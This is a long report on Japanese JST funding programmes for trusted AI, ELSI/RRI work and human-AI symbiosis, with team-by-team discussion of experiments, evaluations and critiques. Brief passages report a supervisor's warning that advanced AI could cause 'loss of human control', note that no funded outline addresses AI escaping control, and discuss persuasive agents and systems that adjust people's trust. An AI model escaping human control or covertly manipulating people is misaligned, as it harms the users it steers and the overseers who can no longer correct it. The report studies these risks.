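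The team ran four experiments with 20 to 200 people each in Indonesia and Afghanistan. In the best-known one, members of different ethnic groups in Afghanistan talked online, and prejudice and anxiety between the groups fell when an AI agent moderated but rose when it did not. Sofia Sahab and colleagues published the work in 2024. In another paper, which Ito lists for fiscal 2023, Rafik Hadfi and colleagues found that such agents increased women's contributions to online debates.

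When American forces left Kabul in August 2021, the team and a partner company kept the discussion system running and hid users' names for their safety. People wrote about their needs and their views of the situation, and the team passed this on to UN-Habitat, the UN's housing and cities agency.

In fiscal 2024 the team held larger trials in Indonesia, with 300 to 500 people. Ito reports that some participants changed their opinions after talking with the agents and that some agreed with opinions the agents put forward. He takes this as a sign that agents are worth including in a discussion. But when the agents talked among themselves, people were less inclined to join in.

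The Afghan result is the more convincing of the two because it compares discussions with and without a moderating agent, although a human moderator might have done just as well. The changes of opinion in Indonesia are harder to interpret, because a persuasive agent could change people's minds without improving the decision. The evaluators of the first five teams saw a similar problem. In JST's *研究領域「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」中間評価（課題評価）結果* (2023), they praise the experiments but tell the team to clarify what it means by "better" agreement and how to judge it objectively. The only evaluators were Aizawa and her advisers, who had backed the project.

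### Explanations people would rather not read

Inui, a specialist in language processing at Tohoku University, wanted AI systems to explain their decisions in words, as a person would. His team combined neural networks with formal logic so that a system's answer would rest on steps that someone could check. In a second line of work, they treated explanation as communication and used methods from the humanities and social sciences to find out what makes people accept an explanation.

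For the second line, the team ran online experiments on false claims and fact-checks. More people than the researchers had expected avoided articles that refuted false claims they believed. 相澤 adds that changing the order or presentation of the articles might help people correct their beliefs.

This finding is awkward for much of the research on explainable AI, which usually aims to make explanations more accurate or easier to follow. Neither improvement helps a reader who never opens the article. But the finding is about fact-checks, and people may behave differently when they have a reason to want the explanation, as with a loan decision.

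In 2023, the evaluators found that the research behind this result was not well enough connected to the team's system design, and they strongly urged the groups to cooperate more.

By then the technical side of the project had changed a great deal. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, after Aizawa had chosen all her teams. HITE had also chosen its projects before then, but most of the CREST teams still had several years to run, and Aizawa could revise their plans every year. Inui's team began studying how large language models store knowledge, and whether the reasoning a model writes out matches what happens inside it. Aizawa also asked JST for extra money where a team needed it, and obtained 111 million yen in four years, more than any HITE project had in total.

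### Trusting a machine the right amount

Seiji Yamada, also of the National Institute of Informatics, studies people who trust an AI too much or too little. Suppose a program reads difficult X-rays correctly 70% of the time and a doctor reads them correctly 85% of the time. The doctor trusts the program too much if they keep accepting its answers on these X-rays, and would trust it too little if the figures were reversed and they kept overruling it.

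Yamada's "trust calibration AI" is meant to estimate, from the choices a person makes while working with an AI, whether they are relying on it too much or too little. If they are, it gives them a "calibration cue", a signal to think again. The person still makes the decision. The team has tried video, virtual reality and mixed reality for these cues, drawing on the idea of a nudge from behavioural economics.

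Aizawa credits the team with the first mathematical framework for this, with equations for over-trust, reliance and performance. In *納得感のある人間-AI協調意思決定を目指す信頼インタラクションデザインの基盤構築と社会浸透* (山田, 2024), Yamada reports that a mixed-reality cue proved effective in an experiment, and that the team had built and tried out a workstation for lung cancer screening. He does not say whether doctors who used it made fewer mistakes. The system needs good estimates of how accurate both the doctor and the program are, and these are hardest to obtain for rare cases.

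Yamada's listed main collaborators work in engineering and biomedicine, and none is a social scientist. The team itself drew on psychology and economics where it needed them. That may well be enough for studying how trust rises and falls, but it is less clear that it is enough for deciding whether a hospital should monitor its doctors' choices to correct their trust in a machine, or who is responsible when a cue misleads someone.

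### Paris, 2022

Some of the area's researchers also met social scientists abroad. In July 2022 computer scientists, brain researchers and scholars from the humanities and social sciences spent three days just north of Paris at the campus of EHESS, a French graduate school of social science. They discussed AI and the brain, AI and trust, and a society in which AI links the physical and digital worlds. Aizawa, Ito, Echizen, Kukita and one of the area's advisers attended from the trusted-AI area, and 18 people came from the EU. The head of the AIP Network Laboratory and Minoru Etoh, who ran the CREST AI area of 2016, also attended.

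That October JST put a seminar about the workshop online, which included a discussion of how hard it was to work across disciplines and between Japan and Europe. Aizawa's list of participants includes no RISTEX programme, although HITE had by then been working on much the same questions for six years.

### What the teams meant by "trusted"

Aizawa surveys her advisers after each of the area's meetings. In November 2023, they told her that some teams had still not shown what they meant by trusted AI, and that cooperation was weak between teams and in some cases within them. They also warned that the teams would have to take care to understand one another, because the researchers from the humanities and social sciences came from different fields with different languages. They suggested a networking event that included these researchers.

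The area lacked a shared definition of trust partly because each applicant had supplied their own. Shinya Takamaeda's team, which works on AI that runs across many small devices, defined a trusted system as one that protects privacy, treats users fairly, adapts to changing conditions and uses little energy. The definition does not include whether anyone actually trusts the system.

In 2024 Aizawa set aside time at two area meetings for discussion in four groups, each mixing team leaders with advisers. In the first attempt, people talked past each other because some teams did not distinguish the person who trusts from the AI being trusted, and discussed only how well the AI should perform.

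Fukushima, a fellow at JST's policy-analysis unit, CRDS, offered a short, intensive series of seminars on earlier research into trust in many fields. The seminars were for all three JST programmes on the subject: Aizawa's area, its PRESTO counterpart and RISTEX's Digital Social Trust. Aizawa got permission to use his slides and recordings as the basis for the group discussions. He also helped her arrange a session on government policy and quality guidelines for AI, which was open to the PRESTO researchers.

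The teams drew on Fukushima's material to distinguish trustworthiness from trust. Trustworthiness is a quality of the AI, which researchers can measure and support with data, while trust is a person's own judgement, which they may make without evidence. One can therefore exist without the other, and many of the teams found this easy to accept.

Ichiro Takeuchi's team works on trustworthiness. A deep-learning model can find a pattern in noise, and ordinary statistical tests are too lenient when a pattern is tested on the same data it was found in. His team developed tests that correct for this. Yamada's team works on the gap between trustworthiness and trust, and in Inui's experiments people avoided trustworthy information.

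Aizawa reports that teams that had aimed only at quality assurance were beginning to rethink their goals. She adds that the two ideas are hard to separate for something like public infrastructure, where people's trust may depend mainly on whether the system works.

A weakness of the distinction between trustworthiness and trust is that someone still has to choose what to measure. Fairness is one of the qualities a trustworthy system should have, and Aizawa herself says that the arrival of AI does not settle what fairness is. If engineers take charge of trustworthiness and leave trust to the social scientists, the social scientists will be studying users' reactions to standards they had no part in setting. Ito's team avoided this because its social scientists designed the standard.

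### The mid-term verdict

An evaluation panel rated the area "excellent" in JST's mid-term report, *CREST「信頼される AIシステムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価報告書*. The panel counted 530 refereed international papers and described Ito's platform as exactly the kind of research that "Trusted AI" called for. It also credited Aizawa with pushing the teams towards a common understanding of a difficult idea.

But the panel found that a few researchers still assumed better-quality AI would automatically be trusted, and it asked her to keep working on this. It also thought cooperation inside the area was too weak, partly because the area had started during the pandemic. It wanted the teams to state, when they publicised their results, which definition of trust they were using, under what conditions it held and what they could not guarantee.

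The panel recommended that the area seek advice from sociologists, company researchers and officials who use technology to change society. It also hoped the area would consider working with RISTEX's related programmes, because public acceptance was central to the area's subject. Until then the area had had little contact with RISTEX beyond sharing an adviser with HITE and being invited to the same seminars as Digital Social Trust. The first five teams were due to finish in March 2026, about a year after Aizawa submitted her report, which left them little time to act on the advice. The last three teams have until March 2028.

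## RInCA and the CREST area on humans and AI, 2020 to 2026

RISTEX opened the Responsible Innovation with Conscience and Agility (RInCA) programme in May 2020, after HITE had chosen its last projects. HITE dealt only with information technology, whereas RInCA covers any emerging technology, from stem cells to flying cars. RInCA also aims to develop methods for ELSI and RRI work that others can reuse, and to train people in this work.

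The programme supervisor, Kaori Karasawa, a social psychologist at the University of Tokyo, sets out her approach in JST's *Responsible Innovation with Conscience and Agility (RInCA) Call for R&D Proposals* (2025). She wants projects to study how people perceive a technology and make decisions about it, including their biases and how much they trust the organisations promoting it. She also wants researchers to start from Japanese society instead of borrowing theories from Europe and the United States, and to learn from earlier disasters such as industrial pollution, mad cow disease and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Two projects have therefore built archives, one on responses to pandemics and one on the history of ethical problems in medicine.

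### RInCA's projects

Like HITE, RInCA at first offered half-year planning studies (JST calls them feasibility studies) as well as full projects. These are the numbers in JST's list:

| Fiscal year | Projects | Planning studies |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 12 |
| 2021 | 5 | 6 |
| 2022 | 6 | 4 |
| 2023 | 3 | – |
| 2024 | 3 | – |
| 2025 | 2 | – |
| Total | 25 | 22 |

JST's *News & Events* has different totals for 2020, 2023 and 2024, with no explanation.

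The planning studies mattered more than they had in HITE. The leaders of nine of the 11 projects that started in 2021 and 2022 had first done a planning study, partly because anyone who accepted a planning grant normally had to apply for a full project at the next call.

Only one of the 25 projects has AI in its title. That project, led by Makoto Usami of Kyoto University from 2021 to 2025, was about autonomy and affinity in how people develop and use AI. Two others, on automated driving and on robots that live with people, depend heavily on AI. A generous count would reach six by adding projects on pupils' data in schools, "smart" communities and mixed traffic. Well over half of the 25 are about medicine, biology, the brain or the pandemic.

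The automated-driving project ran from 2020 to 2024 under Kimihiko Nakano, an engineer at the University of Tokyo's Institute of Industrial Science. He was looking for ways to introduce the technology that suit actual conditions. Having an engineer in charge was a change from HITE, which had approached self-driving cars through criminal law and had to arrange a meeting to hear from the engineers. In December 2021 the programme held a public forum on automated driving and how new forms of transport might shape society.

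Tatsuhiko Inatani, a Kyoto law scholar, leads the robot project, which runs from 2023 to 2027. He was previously on Minoru Asada's HITE team, which asked who should be liable when an autonomous machine does harm. He now studies the ethical, legal and social problems that arise when people form intimate relationships with robots in their homes. These problems may arise even if the robot works perfectly and nobody has an accident.

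Results on AI are hard to find. The five pieces of RInCA research that JST publicised in 2022 were about decarbonisation, genetic testing, molecular robots, meat substitutes and the television audience for the Tokyo Olympics. The work on molecular robots, led by Ken Komiya, who came from a school of computing, continued the collaboration that HITE had started. It described how people in the field had drawn up and then revised their own ethical principles.

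Generative AI is the most obvious gap, since none of the 25 titles mentions it. HITE had chosen all its projects before ChatGPT came out, but RInCA held three calls afterwards. In the 2025 guidelines, Karasawa groups generative AI with synthetic biology and devices that read emotions, as technologies whose problems have not yet become specific. This is an odd classification, because hundreds of millions of people were already using generative AI.

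### What RInCA asks of applicants

For the 2025 call, JST planned to choose about two projects, each lasting up to three and a half years with direct costs of 6 to 12 million yen a year. The call's "basic principle" is that each project works in a specific partnership with people who have a stake in the problem, including the technology's developers. JST says researchers in the humanities and social sciences have done most of the ELSI work so far, and it expects applicants to also connect with laboratories and industry. It gives extra credit for a detailed collaboration plan and welcomes links with technical programmes already running.

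Projects that strengthen the foundations of the field, for instance by comparing countries, building networks or designing ways to evaluate RRI, are an exception and do not need a technical partner. This is reasonable for a programme meant to produce reusable methods, but some of RInCA's work can therefore go ahead without any engineer knowing about it.

JST admits that people from different fields find it hard to form a team, so RInCA runs networking events throughout the year. It also brings its own projects together. According to RISTEX, members of all 17 projects and planning studies then under way, from the first two calls, met in December 2021 to look for issues they had in common. Project leaders who hire young researchers must also say what skills the researchers will learn and where they could use them afterwards. HITE's planners had complained that there was no steady supply of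 such people, and RInCA at least makes training them part of a project leader's job.

JST had not announced a 2026 call on its English news page by 24 April 2026. It had not announced the 2023 to 2025 calls there either, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that RInCA has stopped taking on projects. The two newest projects run until March 2029, and JST can extend a project by up to two years if an evaluation finds that its results could spread further.

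### Does "ELSI" make social science serve innovation?

In April 2021 a revised version of Japan's basic law on science came into force. The old law had excluded research that concerned only the humanities, which people took to include the social sciences. The revised law included this research and also made creating innovation one of its aims.

Some Japanese scholars of science and technology studies saw a worrying connection between these two changes. They argued that the government wanted social scientists mainly to remove obstacles to new technology, and that the term "ELSI" suited this purpose. In their view, the term makes ethical and social questions look like an extra that specialists can deal with after scientists have decided what to build. The specialists then provide a service, and the scientists have less reason to care about the consequences of their own work. The critics wanted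 social scientists to be collaborators with some influence over what gets made. They counted RInCA, then new, as another example of the government's approach.

The critics also had a precedent from the early 2000s, when Japanese policy called for "interactive communication" between scientists and the public, and science and technology studies grew quickly with the funding that followed. But at many of the resulting events, such as science cafés, scientists mostly kept explaining science to an audience. The critics thought their field had taken the funding without changing the government's assumptions.

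RInCA's emphasis on responsible research and innovation (RRI) partly answers the concern that a researcher's only job is to clear obstacles to a technology. Karasawa herself writes that research and deployment still tend to come first and the ethical questions afterwards. RInCA projects are supposed to ask why anyone needs a technology at all, and whether the society it is meant to bring about is a good one. JST adds that this work should not assume the technology will be used.

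However, JST also says that ELSI and RRI should act as a "navigator" for innovation and not put the brakes on research. A navigator normally helps a driver reach a place the driver has already chosen. The outputs JST hopes for include business designs and intellectual property strategies. RISTEX's October 2025 brochure still lists building public acceptance of new technology among the features of its ELSI work. HITE's advisers had worried about being given this role, fearing that people would see them as a shield for the brain-AI scientists.

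The critics' point about scientists handing over responsibility is weaker for RInCA. Nakano and Komiya come from technical fields, as does Seita Emori of the National Institute for Environmental Studies, who led the project on decarbonisation, so in these cases scientists were asking the ethical questions themselves. Some of the critics have since led RInCA projects. They may have decided that the programme left them enough freedom, or it may be hard for a small field to turn down one of its main sources of money.

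Their point about influence still seems right. RInCA does not fund technology development, so it has no funding to withhold, and its rules do not require technical teams to act on a project's findings. Its researchers are fairly free to question a technology but have little power to change it. One way to give them that power could be to put social scientists in the teams that are funded to build the technology, and CREST made a more serious attempt at this in 2025.

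### The 2025 CREST area

The new area serves MEXT's objective of a "safe and comfortable society" in which humans and AI live and work together. Its research supervisor is Kiyoshi Izumi, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo. In JST's *Creation of Interdisciplinary System Foundation for a Symbiotic and Collaborative Society*, Izumi warns that the disorderly growth of advanced AI could lead to unexpected behaviour in the real world and "loss of human control", and he also mentions harm from badly made or malicious AI. He thinks dealing with these risks requires combining information science with fields such as sociology, psychology and economics.

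The area has three themes:

- **Humans and AI living together.** This includes giving people and AI a shared understanding of a situation, building rules of conduct and "common sense" into AI so that it does not threaten people, and preventing people from losing their autonomy or ability to think because they depend on AI.
- **Cooperation among different AIs.** Researchers would make different kinds of AI work together, and find ways to manage and control large groups of them while protecting private data.
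- **Groups of people and AIs working together.** This covers joint discussion and decision-making, the design of social systems, and tests in virtual or real settings.

Izumi also invites research that starts from the humanities and social sciences, such as international comparisons of how far people accept AI, or discussion of the direction AI development should take, which would have fitted easily into HITE.

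Izumi recommends, but does not require, that teams include humanities and social science researchers from the application stage. A team that does not yet know whom it needs may add people later or work with someone from the companion PRESTO area. The call is for teams of natural scientists, mostly in information science, so a sociologist can join a team, but the area is not designed for one to lead it. The recommendation is stronger than in the trusted-AI area, where JST had recommended such members only "if necessary", but weaker than the corresponding rule in RInCA, where working with technical researchers is a basic principle.

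CREST teams can receive up to 300 million yen in direct costs over five and a half years. At that maximum, a team gets about five to nine times as much a year as a RInCA project.

### The first six teams

In 2025, 79 teams applied, 13 reached the interview and Izumi chose six, or 8% of the applicants. In JST's *2025年度 戦略的創造研究推進事業（CREST） 新規採択課題・総括総評* (2025), he says many of the proposals drew on sociology, psychology, economics or philosophy. He praises the winners for looking beyond putting a technology into use and describing how it would change society and how it should then develop further in the changed society.

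This test is more demanding than one of technical quality alone, and it makes engineers think about consequences. But it favours applicants who expect to change society a lot. A team that planned to study whether people would be better off without a certain kind of AI might struggle to score well. Critics of ELSI policy raised a concern close to this one.

JST's *Symbiotic AI Interdisciplinary System* gives the members and plans of each team. The last column below relies mainly on members' departments.

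| Leader | Aim | Members from the humanities or social sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Tetsunari Inamura, Tamagawa University | A digital "twin" that helps people change their habits | Makoto Kureha, philosopher |
| Kazutoshi Sasahara, Institute of Science Tokyo | AI that builds trust and resistance to fake news | Tasuku Igarashi, psychologist |
| Kazunori Terada, Gifu University | AI that infers what people think and feel, and proposes solutions that suit everyone | None, but one member works in psychiatry |
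| Itsuki Noda, Hokkaido University | Simulations for planning transport, disaster prevention and towns | Munenari Inoguchi, policy science; Nobutsugu Kanzaki, liberal studies |
| Daisuke Bekki, Ochanomizu University | Using linguistics to check and improve language models | Linguists, if they count |
| Taro Maeda, University of Osaka | Communication between humans and AI through body language | None |

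Three of the six teams therefore include people from the humanities or social sciences, or four if linguistics is counted. Linguists are central to the technical work of Bekki's team. A language model's reasoning is hard to inspect, so the team plans to run each problem through both the model and a "linguistic pipeline", which works out the meaning of sentences in steps that a linguist can examine and correct. The pipeline would check the model's reasoning and supply a reward signal for further training. The team will first measure how well each approach understands language by itself. Bekki writes in *The Nexus of Human-LLM Interaction* that the project runs until March 2031.

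Sasahara's plan raises harder ethical questions. He had worked on fake news in the trusted-AI area, in a team led by Isao Echizen, who is now a member of Sasahara's team. Their new system would estimate a person's "trust readiness" and adjust it. This could protect people from false information, but it could also help those spreading it by making people more willing to trust. Terada's system would also send people signals meant to change their behaviour, although his team promises to preserve their autonomy. One of the team's test cases is decisions that doctors and patients make together.

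None of the six project outlines mentions AI escaping human control, the most serious risk that Izumi named. Bekki's checks on a model's reasoning probably come closest to addressing it. Only Maeda's outline covers communication between AI systems, so the second theme, which includes controlling large groups of AIs, has received little attention so far. Izumi planned further calls for fiscal 2026 and 2027, which could fill these gaps.

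### Inamura's digital twins

Inamura's team is developing what it calls "Self Mirroring Twins", agents that resemble their user. Unusually, the team wants to adjust continuously how far the user experiences the twin as "me" or as someone else. It hopes to use this to help people improve their way of life or recover through rehabilitation.

Suppose a woman who has had a stroke is practising lifting her arm, and her twin does the exercise with her. If the twin feels like herself, she may experience its smoother movement as her own and gain confidence. If it feels like another person, she may treat it more like a coach. A therapist might want to start with one and move gradually to the other. (This example is only an illustration, as the team has not published its trials.)

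The project has five connected parts, in which the members will build the platform, develop applications for rehabilitation, make computational models of how behaviour changes, measure users' brain activity and other body signals, and write ELSI guidelines. Besides Inamura and the philosopher Kureha, the team has a member in Nagoya University's medical school and two from the University of Osaka, including Asada.

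It makes sense to have a philosopher on the project because its main claim is partly philosophical. The team wants behaviour change to be "self-directed", but if a patient changes her habits because of a twin that she experiences as part of herself, it is unclear whether she or the twin directed the change. Experiencing the twin this way makes it helpful, but could also make its influence hard to notice and resist. A HITE project had already found a related problem, that a person may take the blame for a machine's mistake when the machine feels like part of their body.

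Kureha will be involved while the engineers are still deciding how the twin works, a goal of RRI that HITE rarely achieved. But the guidelines will come from a team whose success depends on the twins being useful. HITE insisted on staying independent of the brain-AI project to avoid this kind of conflict. It would be a good sign if the guidelines ruled out some uses that the team's technology makes possible.

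### The PRESTO area and the call with France

The companion PRESTO area, led by Naomi Yamashita of Kyoto University, has the same three themes but funds individuals. Each can receive up to 40 million yen over three and a half years, about as much as the best-funded RInCA team.

In her call for 2026, Yamashita asks for ways to detect early signs of the social problems that AI will cause and to prevent those problems, which was almost the same as HITE's aim. She welcomes perspectives from the humanities, social sciences, medicine, education and law, but like Izumi she aims the funding at natural scientists and recommends that they exchange ideas with researchers in other fields. One of her examples is stopping AI agents from pushing a discussion forward on their own. This might matter because, in Takayuki Ito's earlier trials in the trusted-AI area, people were less inclined to join in when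 the agents talked to one another.

Yamashita's slides of April 2026 show ten projects from the first call. One researcher is studying how to explain who or what caused an accident when human and AI drivers share the road, a question HITE had approached through law. Daiju Ueda, a professor of medicine, is measuring bias in language models that hospitals might use. According to JST's *Symbiotic AI Fundamentals*, he will test several models, including Japanese ones, for bias by race, age, gender and social position, then develop a framework for managing the risks.

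From fiscal 2026, JST gave international work more weight in choosing CREST and PRESTO projects (*FY2026 Call for Proposals Now Open*, 2026). Izumi's area is one of two in that year's joint call with the French research agency ANR. According to ANR (2026), each project needs at least one team from each country, and the partners had to send the same proposal to both agencies by 2 June 2026. French teams can receive up to 500,000 euros per project over five years, and both agencies must agree to fund a project. The trusted-AI area had rejected all eight of its joint proposals with France, so this funding is not easy to get. The shared selection criteria do not mention social scientists.

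### The people who link CREST and RISTEX

Yuko Murakami, the philosopher of information who advised both HITE and the trusted-AI area, is now one of Izumi's ten advisers, which gives her some say over large technical projects. However, few of the other advisers come from the humanities or social sciences. In JST's list, none of the ten has a post in a faculty of sociology, psychology or economics, the fields Izumi named as examples of what the area needs. The trusted-AI area at least had a specialist in communications law as well as Murakami.

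Hirotaka Osawa, another of the ten, led HITE's project on imagining future AI through science fiction. In 2021 RInCA gave him a planning grant to develop science fiction as a tool for RRI, but he did not later lead a full RInCA project. He works in a faculty of science and technology, so he brings experience of RISTEX more than a background in social science. Ito, also an adviser, knows from his own CREST team what social scientists can contribute to building a system.

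Asada has moved furthest into the technical work. In HITE he asked whether the law should treat an autonomous machine as a person. He is now helping Inamura's team build a machine that its user may experience as part of herself. As a roboticist, he could have been recruited by CREST without HITE, but he had already worked with lawyers and philosophers on responsibility for several years when he joined the project.

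These links depend on individuals. Izumi's call commits the area to working with the AIP Network Laboratory and related institutes such as RIKEN's AI centre, but does not mention RISTEX. RInCA welcomes proposals that connect with existing technical programmes, so a RInCA team could offer to work with one of Izumi's CREST teams, which would be free to decline.
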